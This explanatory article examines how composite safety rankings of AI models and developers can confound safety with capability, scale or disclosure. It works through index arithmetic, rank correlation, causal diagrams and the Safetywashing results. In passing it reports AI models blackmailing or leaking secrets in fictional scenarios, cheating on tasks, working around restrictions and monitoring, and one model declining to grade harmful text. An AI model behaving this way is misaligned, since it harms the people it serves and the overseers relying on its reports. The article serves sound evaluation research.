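# Confounding in composite indices that rank AI models and developers on safety

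## What safety rankings of AI models and developers are made of

A safety ranking of AI models or companies is usually a composite index, a single score that combines several measurements, called indicators. An indicator might be the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses, or an expert's grade for a company's whistleblowing policy. Academic groups, non-profits and security companies have published such rankings since 2023. All of these rankings are subject to confounding, which here means that a score can rise because a model has become more capable in general, or because a company is larger or discloses more, even though neither has become safer.

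A recent case is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies for the institute, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute had picked the companies partly from a leaderboard of model capability, and DeepSeek, in eighth place, had no model in that leaderboard's top ten at the time. The institute also sent every company a questionnaire. The five companies that answered took the first five places, although Z.ai, in fifth, scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba Cloud, which was sixth and did not answer. Anthropic may have earned its place, but a reader cannot tell from the ranking alone whether it came first by being safer, or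 by being more capable, larger or more open about its work.

### From measurements to a rank

The maker of an index chooses indicators and scores every entry on each one. The maker then puts the scores on a common scale (normalisation), gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weighted scores and sorts the entries by total. An invented example with three models shows the arithmetic.

Suppose the maker picks three indicators: the share of harmful requests that a model refuses; the share of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that succeed against it; and its overconfidence, meaning the gap between the confidence it states on hard exam questions and the share it gets right. A high figure is good for refusals and bad for the other two, and the indicators spread over quite different ranges, so the raw figures cannot simply go into a sum. A common remedy is to give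 the best model on each indicator a 1 and the worst a 0, and to place the rest in proportion:

normalised score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

For instance, 40% of jailbreaks succeed against Model B, compared with 50% against the worst model and 10% against the best. Its normalised score is (40 − 50) / (10 − 50) = 0.25. With equal weights, the index is the average of the three normalised scores.

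| Model | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks that succeed | Overconfidence | Normalised scores | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 20 points | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| B | 98% | 40% | 40 points | 1, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.58 | 2 |
| C | 94% | 50% | 60 points | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 3 |

Model A ranks first although it refuses the fewest harmful requests. An index maker who cared most about refusals might give them half the weight and each of the other two measures a quarter. With the same measurements, model B would then lead by 0.69 to 0.50.

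Building a real index involves judgement at every step, including the early ones that look like bookkeeping. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Stanford University ranked language models. An earlier survey had found 102 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) published since 2018, of which developers and evaluators had used only 12 on leading models. The Stanford team chose five benchmarks. For four of these, it used other language models to grade whether each answer was harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one candidate, graded poorly because it often declined to look at harmful text; on the hardest set of answers, it returned a usable verdict only 73% of the time. The team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B instead, and averaged their verdicts.

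In the last step, HELM Safety takes the unweighted mean of the five benchmark scores, each between 0 and 1. In figures that the Future of Life Institute (2025) copied from the leaderboard in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, for a mean of 0.97. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 even though it scored 0.40 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, because its other four scores were above 0.9.

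### Rankings of models and rankings of developers

To rank models, evaluators give each one the same prompts or tasks and score its responses. Rankings of developers use grades that experts or researchers assign based mostly on published policies, technical reports, survey answers and news coverage. A developer may have dozens of models, and much of what matters in its conduct, such as who can halt a release or what happens to an employee who reports a danger, doesn't show up in a model's answers.

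HELM Safety, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, belongs to the first group. It ranks language models on discrimination, violence, fraud and similar harms. The first version covered 24 models, which the team selected for their performance on popular capability benchmarks. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page uses results for 81 models from version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard. The page marks HarmBench as saturated, which normally means that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart.

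The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, also ranks models in its Risk Index. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the index averages results from six tests of hazardous behaviour, including helping with dangerous biology and deceiving under pressure, into a score from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center ranks many of the same models on capability as well, so readers can compare the two rankings.

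Gray Swan, a security company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, launched the newest of the model rankings, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, at the start of December 2026. The tracker has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, which the company wrote itself and keeps private so that the questions do not leak into training data. Its front page shows results for one benchmark at a time, with no overall score, and the order of the models depends heavily on the benchmark. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for not cheating on tasks, while two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads. *Gray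 Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models Gray Swan tests, also use its security platform. Gray Swan says that it pays for the public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over them.

The AI Safety Index is the broadest ranking of developers, with 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to governance, which reviewers weigh at their own discretion. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower and scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, the data and computing power behind them, and their use after release (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists 13 companies and 100 indicators, with IBM first at 95 points and xAI and the image-generation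 company Midjourney last at 14.

Capability and training compute are often suspected of distorting rankings of models, while the suspected factors for developers are staff, revenue and how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, so its reviewers struggle to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't disclose its practices. The Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure, so differences in how much companies publish don't distort it. A high score on that index is good evidence of openness but, on its own, rather weak evidence of safety.

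Rankings of developers can also include scores for their models. The AI Safety Index counts the results of each company's flagship model on HELM Safety and the Center for AI Safety's benchmarks among its indicators. If capability inflates a model's scores on those benchmarks, some of that inflation carries over to its developer's grade.

### Who uses the rankings

Other reports are the best-documented users. The yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI relies on the Transparency Index for one of its main findings on responsible AI: Stanford HAI (2026) reports that companies grew less transparent, with the average score falling from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The Transparency Index's own site gives 41.)

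Safety rankings are partly meant for businesses that buy or deploy AI. Gray Swan wants its tracker to help them judge the risk of adopting a particular model. Its co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes developers will start to compete on safety as they do on capability. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the AI Safety Index to its technology-trade readers as a matter of vendor governance, and cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use.

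The makers also hope to influence the companies they rank. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's survey already affects discussions inside the companies, and he points out that more than half of them now answer it. The response rate is weak evidence of influence, because answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade by filling in the form, whatever it does about safety. Mistral, which did not answer, objected in the same article that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add the safety controls their own setting requires.

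### Correlation, rank correlation and confounding

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. Its usual form, the Pearson coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one, and a value near 0 means no straight line fits them well.

Suppose the maker of the invented index adds two more models, D and E, and looks up the scores of all five on a set of general capability benchmarks.

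| Model | Capability score | Capability rank | Safety index | Safety rank | Rank difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 2 | 0.58 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 4 | 0.30 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 0.17 | 5 | 0 |

The Pearson coefficient between capability and the safety index is 0.93. It has an awkward property, though: one extreme value can dominate it. If model A had scored 800 on some open-ended capability scale, with nothing else changed, the coefficient would drop to 0.55. Rank correlation, in the form named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, avoids this by throwing away the scores and keeping only the positions. When there are no ties, the formula is

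ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Here the squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and it stays at 0.9 whether model A scores 80 or 800. Since the product of an index is an order, this is generally the more useful figure. The rank correlation, across models, between a safety score and a capability score is the capability correlation of that safety score.

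With five models, 5 of the 120 possible orders would match the capability ranking at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a result about 4% of the time. Single comparisons are even weaker evidence. When the Center for AI Safety launched its rankings, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on capability but ninth on the Risk Index, while Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second on capability and safest on the Risk Index, with a score of 33.6. This shows that the most capable model is not always the safest, but two models are too few to show whether capability and safety go together across the whole list.

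The cause of a correlation cannot be inferred from its strength. For example, a small hospital that takes mostly routine cases may have a better survival rate than a trauma centre with more skilful surgeons, because its patients were less ill when they arrived. A ranking of surgeons based on these survival rates would confound their skill with the condition of their patients. A safety index can similarly confound safety with capability, scale or disclosure.

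The invented index contains an example of this. Suppose that models A, B and C all state 80% confidence in every answer, and that model A gets 60% of the exam questions right, model B 40% and model C 20%. Their overconfidence is then 20, 40 and 60 points, as in the first table, and the differences come entirely from the models' knowledge. Those differences gave model A its lead. Without the overconfidence indicator, the averages become 0.50 for model A, 0.63 for model B and 0.25 for model C, which puts model B first.

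A high correlation with capability can have other explanations. The developers of the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, so their models could deserve high scores on both. A low correlation does not rule out confounding, because capability may raise a model's score on one indicator and lower it on another, and the two effects can cancel in the average. For example, a more capable model may be better at recognising when it is likely to be wrong, but also give more useful answers to someone planning an attack. Even the overconfidence indicator could reasonably stay in an index meant to measure the danger of misleading people, since a model that is wrong less often while sounding sure will mislead fewer of them.

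## Deciding what the index should measure and when a link with capability is an error

A link between a safety score and capability can be an error in one index and valid in another, as with the overconfidence indicator. So an index maker has to decide what property the index should measure, called the construct, before looking for confounding.

### Four constructs that go by the name of safety

Propensity is how readily a model attempts harmful or dishonest behaviour, whether or not it succeeds. The strength of safeguards is how well refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits stop harm that a user or the model attempts. Total risk is the expected harm from a model in use. It usually grows with capability, because a stronger model can do more damage when something goes wrong. The quality of practices is how carefully a developer tests its models, watches them after release and decides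 what to release.

Evaluators have mostly measured what models can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also assessing propensity, because a dangerous capability causes harm only if the model or someone using it exercises that capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but persuades fewer people than it could because it has little tendency to manipulate. The paper's experiments covered four traits, including risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions on subjects beyond one's knowledge. Systems of similar capability differed in these traits, and the differences predicted their performance on tasks.

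A little arithmetic shows how propensity, safeguards and total risk fit together. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) estimates separately how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, add a rule from safety engineering, that risk is likelihood times severity. Together these give

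expected harm = attempts × share of attempts that succeed × damage per success

Suppose an older model attempts 10 harmful actions per million tasks, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs $1,000. The expected harm is 10 × 0.10 × $1,000 = $1,000. A newer model attempts only 4, but half succeed because it is better at getting around restrictions, and each success costs $5,000 because people trust it with more important systems. Its expected harm is 4 × 0.50 × $5,000 = $10,000, ten times the older model's, even though it is less than half as prone to misbehave. If its developer then adds monitoring that reduces the success rate to 5%, the expected harm falls to $1,000, although the model is as inclined to misbehave as before.

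In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, for harm that the model might do on its own initiative. The assessment left out deliberate misuse.

| Construct | Anthropic's finding on Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Propensity | The best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that kept closest to intended behaviour |
| Strength of safeguards | Better monitoring than for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, but the new model was also better at working around restrictions |
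| Total risk | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Quality of practices | Errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which Anthropic thought tolerable for this model and unacceptable for more capable ones |

Among the Claude models released by then, Mythos Preview would rank first in an index of propensity and last in an index of total risk. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compared it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice does. Presumably this is because clients follow the guide up harder routes than they would a novice. An index of practices would have to count the errors against Anthropic but also credit it for finding and publishing them, which a less careful company might not have done.

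A later pair of products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows the difference between propensity and safeguards most clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. An index of safeguards should score Fable well above Mythos, while an index that tries to measure the underlying model's propensity should give them the same score.

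The card also shows that a model's result on one construct predicts little about its result on another. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in an audit of misaligned behaviour, but it was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection (attacks through hidden instructions) and its strongest at cyber tasks. Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because, it said, recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it more uncertain. So an estimate of total risk can also change because of what a developer has learned since the last estimate.

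These are a developer's judgements of its own models. They are decent evidence that the constructs can diverge, but weaker evidence of where each model stands. Total risk is probably the hardest of the four to assess. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with the "low" rating for the next pair of models, but complained that such ratings remain "a function of vibes", with no stated number that would trigger a higher one.

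### How capability and a safety score come to be linked

Once index makers have decided what the index should measure, they can ask why its scores are correlated with capability. A diagram with arrows from cause to effect helps them answer this and decide whether to adjust for capability. The simplest way to adjust is to compare each model only with models that are about equally capable.

Capability may raise the score and leave safety as it was:

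capability → score ← safety

ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgement, is probably a case where the link with capability is an error. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that ETHICS scores had a correlation of 0.82 with capability. A model that can tell that lying to a customer is wrong may still lie to one, so the benchmark mostly measures what the model knows. In an index of propensity, that knowledge contaminates the score, so adjusting for capability is right. A test of behaviour would be better still, because when capability accounts for most of a score, the part left after adjustment may be largely noise.

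Greater capability can also lower a safety score. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models through three benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. The model came last at recognising harmless records as harmless, and next to last at resisting hidden instructions. AgentHarm counts a harmful task that the agent tries and fails as safe, so the model may have come first partly because it was incompetent. Rewarding that incompetence would be an error in an index of propensity, but not in an index of total risk, because a failed attack does no damage.

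Capability may also make a model safer in fact:

capability → safety → score

Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents. An agent that better understands a company's file system will delete fewer files by mistake. A buyer who wants to avoid lost files has no reason to care whether that improvement came from a safety team or from a larger training run, and adjusting the index for capability would hide some of it. A funder who wants to know what a developer's safety work added would want the adjustment, because the better understanding would have come with the larger model anyway.

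A common cause, such as spending, may raise both:

capability ← spending → safety → score

Capability and safety can correlate because rich developers spend heavily on both, even if capability does nothing for safety. A reader made this objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), a summary of the Safetywashing study, arguing that more capable models came out later and had probably received more safety work as well. One of the study's authors agreed that the correlations do not show a causal link, and suggested calculating them within a single family of models or among models trained by similar methods.

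Adjusting for capability is risky when well-funded models tend to be both safer and more capable. Their extra safety is real, and the adjustment removes part of it, so the unadjusted score is better for choosing a model. Finding out whether capability itself makes models safer requires holding spending constant, which is difficult because developers seldom publish what they spend on safety.

Comparing models from the same developer is a rough substitute. Wang and colleagues did this for six developers with at least four models each. They measured safety by how often a model avoided blackmailing people or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and by how well it resisted jailbreaks. The correlation between safety and capability was positive within some developers and negative within others, averaging −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Across all the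 models the figures were −0.16 and +0.34, so differences between companies were not hiding or creating a strong link. Yet among models of similar capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in ranks for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half for resisting jailbreaks. What a company does apart from scaling up seems to matter a good deal, though these estimates are shaky because there are only a handful of models per company.

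Finally, capability may add to the danger:

capability → more harm possible → less safety → lower score

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a benchmark of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, is the standard example of a safety score that falls as capability rises. Ren and colleagues gave models lower scores for more hazardous knowledge, and found correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88. Total risk can also rise with capability in cheaper models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable model in its class, rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

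Adjusting for capability would be a serious mistake in an index of total risk. The adjusted score would compare a model's hazardous knowledge with what is normal for its capability, so a strong model with slightly less than its peers could rank above a weak model with almost none. But the adjusted score would suit an index of how well developers suppress hazardous knowledge, because developers should get no credit for knowledge a model lacks only because it is weak.

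Opposite effects of capability can cancel within one indicator as well as between indicators. A more capable model may detect jailbreaks more often but give the attacker far more useful answers when one succeeds. An index maker who suspects both effects could use one indicator for how often attacks succeed and another for how much the answers would help the attacker.

### Why adding indicators does not remove a shared confounder

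Averaging benchmarks cancels some of their individual faults, as index makers often hope, but it does not cancel faults that all the benchmarks share. The effect of capability on scores is the obvious candidate for a shared fault.

Suppose that capability has no effect on safety, and that every indicator is built in the same way:

indicator = 0.6 × capability + 0.3 × safety + noise

Suppose capability, safety and each indicator have a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely scores spread), capability and safety are independent, and the noise in each indicator is independent of everything else. Capability has a coefficient of 0.60, so it contributes 0.60² = 0.36 of an indicator's variance. Safety has a coefficient of 0.30, so it contributes 0.30² = 0.09. Noise contributes the remaining 0.55. With variances of 1, the coefficients are also the correlations, so a single indicator correlates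 0.60 with capability and 0.30 with safety.

The mean of ten such indicators keeps the terms 0.6 × capability and 0.3 × safety unchanged, because every indicator contains them. The ten noise terms partly cancel, so the noise variance falls to a tenth, 0.055. The variance of the mean is therefore 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.055 = 0.505, and its standard deviation is √0.505 ≈ 0.711. Dividing each coefficient by 0.711 gives correlations of 0.84 with capability and 0.42 with safety.

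| Indicators in the mean | Correlation with capability | Correlation with safety | Share of variance that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 11% |
| No limit | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0% |

Adding indicators raises the index's correlation with safety, but its correlation with capability stays exactly twice as high. The index also looks much more trustworthy, because two separate indices of ten indicators each would correlate at 0.89, while two single indicators correlate at only 0.45. This agreement would not prove that the indices measure safety, since capability accounts for four fifths of the variance they share.

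Averaging still helps once capability has been removed from the indicators. If the index maker could subtract 0.6 × capability from every indicator, a single indicator would correlate 0.38 with safety, and the mean of ten would correlate 0.79. The mean would also reach 0.79 without any subtraction if capability entered five of the ten indicators with a coefficient of +0.6 and the other five with −0.6, because the capability terms would cancel. Real indicators are unlikely to balance this exactly, and where a negative link with capability reflects a real danger, such as hazardous knowledge, cancelling it would hide the danger.

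All of this treats the capability term as pure error. In an index of accidents, some of the 0.6 might belong there.

### Whether safety must be separable from capability

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, would settle much of this by definition. They define AI safety, as a field of research, as a set of goals that are "empirically separable" from general progress in capability. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, they reason, researchers and funders should work on problems that will remain. They also want to stop what they call safetywashing, in which a developer presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. (*Safety Washing*, a later paper, uses the phrase more broadly, *Safety Washing* being concerned with any benchmark result that overstates how safe a model is in practice.)

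They call a safety benchmark separable if developers cannot improve its score just by training a larger model, even if the score correlates with capability. Hazardous knowledge passes this test despite its strong negative correlation. In their summary with adamk, they state that some safety properties correlate with capability and others don't. They focus on benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, and set aside diagnostic ones, which check whether a model has crossed some threshold. Their concern applies fully to a composite index, because a public ranking encourages developers to raise their scores on every indicator in it.

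The usual reply is that a property can matter for safety and still improve with scale. Yu and colleagues, for example, take AI safety to be the effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition does not require safety to be separable from capability, and it fits ordinary usage better than one that does. People still call brakes a safety feature even though every new car has good ones.

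The separability argument is strong as advice on where to spend research money, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for building an index. First, the index would leave out the accident-prone agent's file deletions, which matter to the people who lose the files. Second, the meaning of safety would depend on which models exist. The reader who raised the common cause pointed out that if developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models, safety scores for hazardous knowledge will begin to rise with capability. The author who replied hoped for this kind of result, ideally a training recipe that ties every safety property to capability. If such a recipe worked, every safety benchmark would correlate highly with capability because the problems had been solved, and there would be no safety research left to do under the separability definition.

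The harm-based definition has the opposite weakness. Almost any improvement reduces some harm, so a developer could call each larger model safer because of its exam results. Some researchers make a version of this argument for alignment with human wishes. They say it needs separate work even if it correlates with capability, because a model's goals may fail in unfamiliar situations where its skills still hold up. Ren and colleagues have a good answer to this. The researchers may be right, but benchmarks that improve steadily with scale are not detecting the failures they fear and should not be treated as measures of them.

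Another argument is that smarter systems will behave better, as more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative. The evidence so far gives it little support. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality, as rated by users, and their tendency to avoid harmful actions. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. In an enlarged set of 40 it was −0.16, though the difference may be due to chance. Models varied widely, with Mistral-Large blackmailing or leaking in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Fictional scenarios are an imperfect guide to behavior in real use, but given these results an index maker cannot assume that more capable models have either better or worse propensities.

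Yu and colleagues argue that capability benchmarks describe how well a model performs, whereas safety benchmarks judge its potential to do harm. GPT-5 beats GPT-2, a model from 2019, at practically everything, but may still be judged less safe because it can produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 cannot. If this is right, a negative link between safety scores and capability belongs in the index, and adjusting it away would be an error.

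The argument is sound for total risk, and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview is an example of it. It doesn't apply to propensity or safeguards, where GPT-2 shouldn't rank high just because it can't do damage. Ranking models by potential for harm alone also puts the weakest at the top, which doesn't help a hospital or bank that needs a capable one. An index of total risk therefore has to count the harm that safeguards prevent, and it is most informative when it compares models that could do the same job.

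An index meant to measure risk would need data that few benchmarks supply. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which don't measure how severe a failure is or how often the situation arises. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Of the 210, 170 tested only for known risks with predefined triggers, and 143 used single exchanges with a model, although many people now use models as agents over long tasks. When Yu and colleagues combined failure rates with estimates of how common harmful requests are in real use, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

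## Measuring how closely safety scores follow capability and training compute

Anyone with a table of benchmark scores can calculate how closely a safety score follows capability, but what that link means depends on the construct being measured. The usual method comes from Safetywashing (Ren et al., 2024).

### From a table of scores to a capability correlation

The procedure starts with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They made one table for 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, and another for 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

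The next step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. If models average 60 on MMLU with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 75 becomes 1.5.

Principal component analysis then reduces the 12 columns to a single capability score. With only two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a sheet of paper. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, so the points would form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the line that runs through the cloud in its longest direction, and a model's capability score is its position along that line. With 12 benchmarks the cloud has 12 dimensions, but the idea is the same. In practice the score is a weighted sum,

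capability score = w₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)

with weights that spread the models out as far as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or the spread could grow without limit.) Benchmarks that move closely with the others get more weight. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct came first with 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B Chat last with −7.56.

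The component captured 78.3% of the variance in the base models' scores and 70.8% in the chat models'. A plain average of the standardised scores captures almost as much for the chat models, so an index maker can safely use it instead. If b benchmarks have an average correlation of r with one another, equal weights capture a share of (1 + (b − 1) × r) / b of the variance. The chat models' 12 benchmarks correlated 0.675 on average, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12 = 70%. When a reader of the summary by adamk and colleagues asked why they had not averaged the scores, one of them called the component a more principled way to choose weights, but expected an average to give very similar results.

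In the last step, Ren and colleagues adjusted each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model, for example by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones. They then calculated each benchmark's capability correlation using Spearman's method.

For the compute correlation, they put training compute in place of the capability score. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. Where no figure was public, they estimated it as

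compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the learned numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of words it learned from. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would have taken 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

Capability and compute correlated at 0.965 among the base models, so the correlation between safety scores and compute adds little independent evidence to the correlation between safety scores and capability. But it doesn't depend on the choice of capability benchmarks.

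Training compute is much less useful for recent models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability scale. Its data include a compute estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compute is also a poor substitute for a capability score across generations of models, because the same amount of compute produces more capability as training methods improve. By Epoch AI's estimates, one of them marked as speculative, Grok 4 (July 2025) took about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) but scores slightly lower on the index (147.1 against 149.7).

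### Which benchmarks followed capability in 2024

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, such as 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. The table gives their main results for chat models as decimals.

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | | | |
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (conversations, graded by a model) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
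| | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice (common misconceptions) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| | QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Fixed trick questions | ANLI | 0.82 | 0.86 |
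| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| **Low** | | | |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Jailbreaks | Three methods of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 | −0.09 to −0.23 |
| **Negative** | | | |
| Harmful tendencies | Sycophancy (repeating the user's own view) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (conduct in text games) | −0.50 | −0.32 |
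| Hazardous knowledge | Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | −0.81 to −0.88 | −0.83 to −0.91 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are meant to measure alignment with what people want, and people usually want the cleverer answer. The correlations are high for fixed trick questions and low for jailbreaks, and image classifiers show a similar pattern. Their accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with general accuracy, while their resistance to images altered by an attacker had a correlation of −0.42.

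The study's best-known result is that about half of the benchmarks had high correlations. That share depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA because its makers had proposed it for research on oversight, but Wang and colleagues use it as half of their measure of capability. Without GPQA and QuALITY, which test little besides knowledge and reading, the share would be somewhat lower.

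The correlation can also depend on the metric as much as on the topic. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. The root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and the actual share of right answers, had a correlation of 0.20.

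The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and the average of p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers the model gets right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always states 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their Brier scores come entirely from the second term, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the first model ranks higher because it answers more questions correctly, even though the two are equally well calibrated.

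TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on how the benchmark is scored. The multiple-choice version correlated 0.81 with the chat models' capability. When the models wrote their own answers, the share of truthful answers correlated only 0.33, perhaps partly because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. A score that also required the answer to be informative correlated 0.73. Index makers therefore need to calculate the correlation for the exact metric they use, since a published figure for "TruthfulQA" may be for another version.

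### Where to draw the line

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815, and that their own capability benchmarks correlate at 0.675 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range is about as close to capability as capability benchmarks are to each other. Ren and colleagues don't derive the 0.40 threshold. A reasonable defence, which they don't offer, is that it lies about two standard deviations below the average for capability benchmarks (0.675 − 2 × 0.143 = 0.39).

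The cutoff also applies in only one direction. One jailbreak method's correlation of −0.43 counts as low, but +0.43 would not. This makes sense for catching safetywashing, because developers can't boast of a score that falls as their models become more capable. It makes less sense for an index, because a benchmark that lowers the score of every capable model confounds the ranking as much as one that raises it. Index makers should look at the size of the correlation first, then use its sign to work out the cause.

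With 26 models, moreover, a correlation near the line could easily belong on either side of it. The standard way to put an interval around a correlation r from n models is to convert it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), and convert both ends back. For r = 0.40 and n = 26, z is 0.42 and the margin is 0.41. Converted back, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.68. (The formula is designed for the Pearson coefficient and gives slightly too narrow an interval for ranks.) MT-Bench is on firmer ground, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.90.

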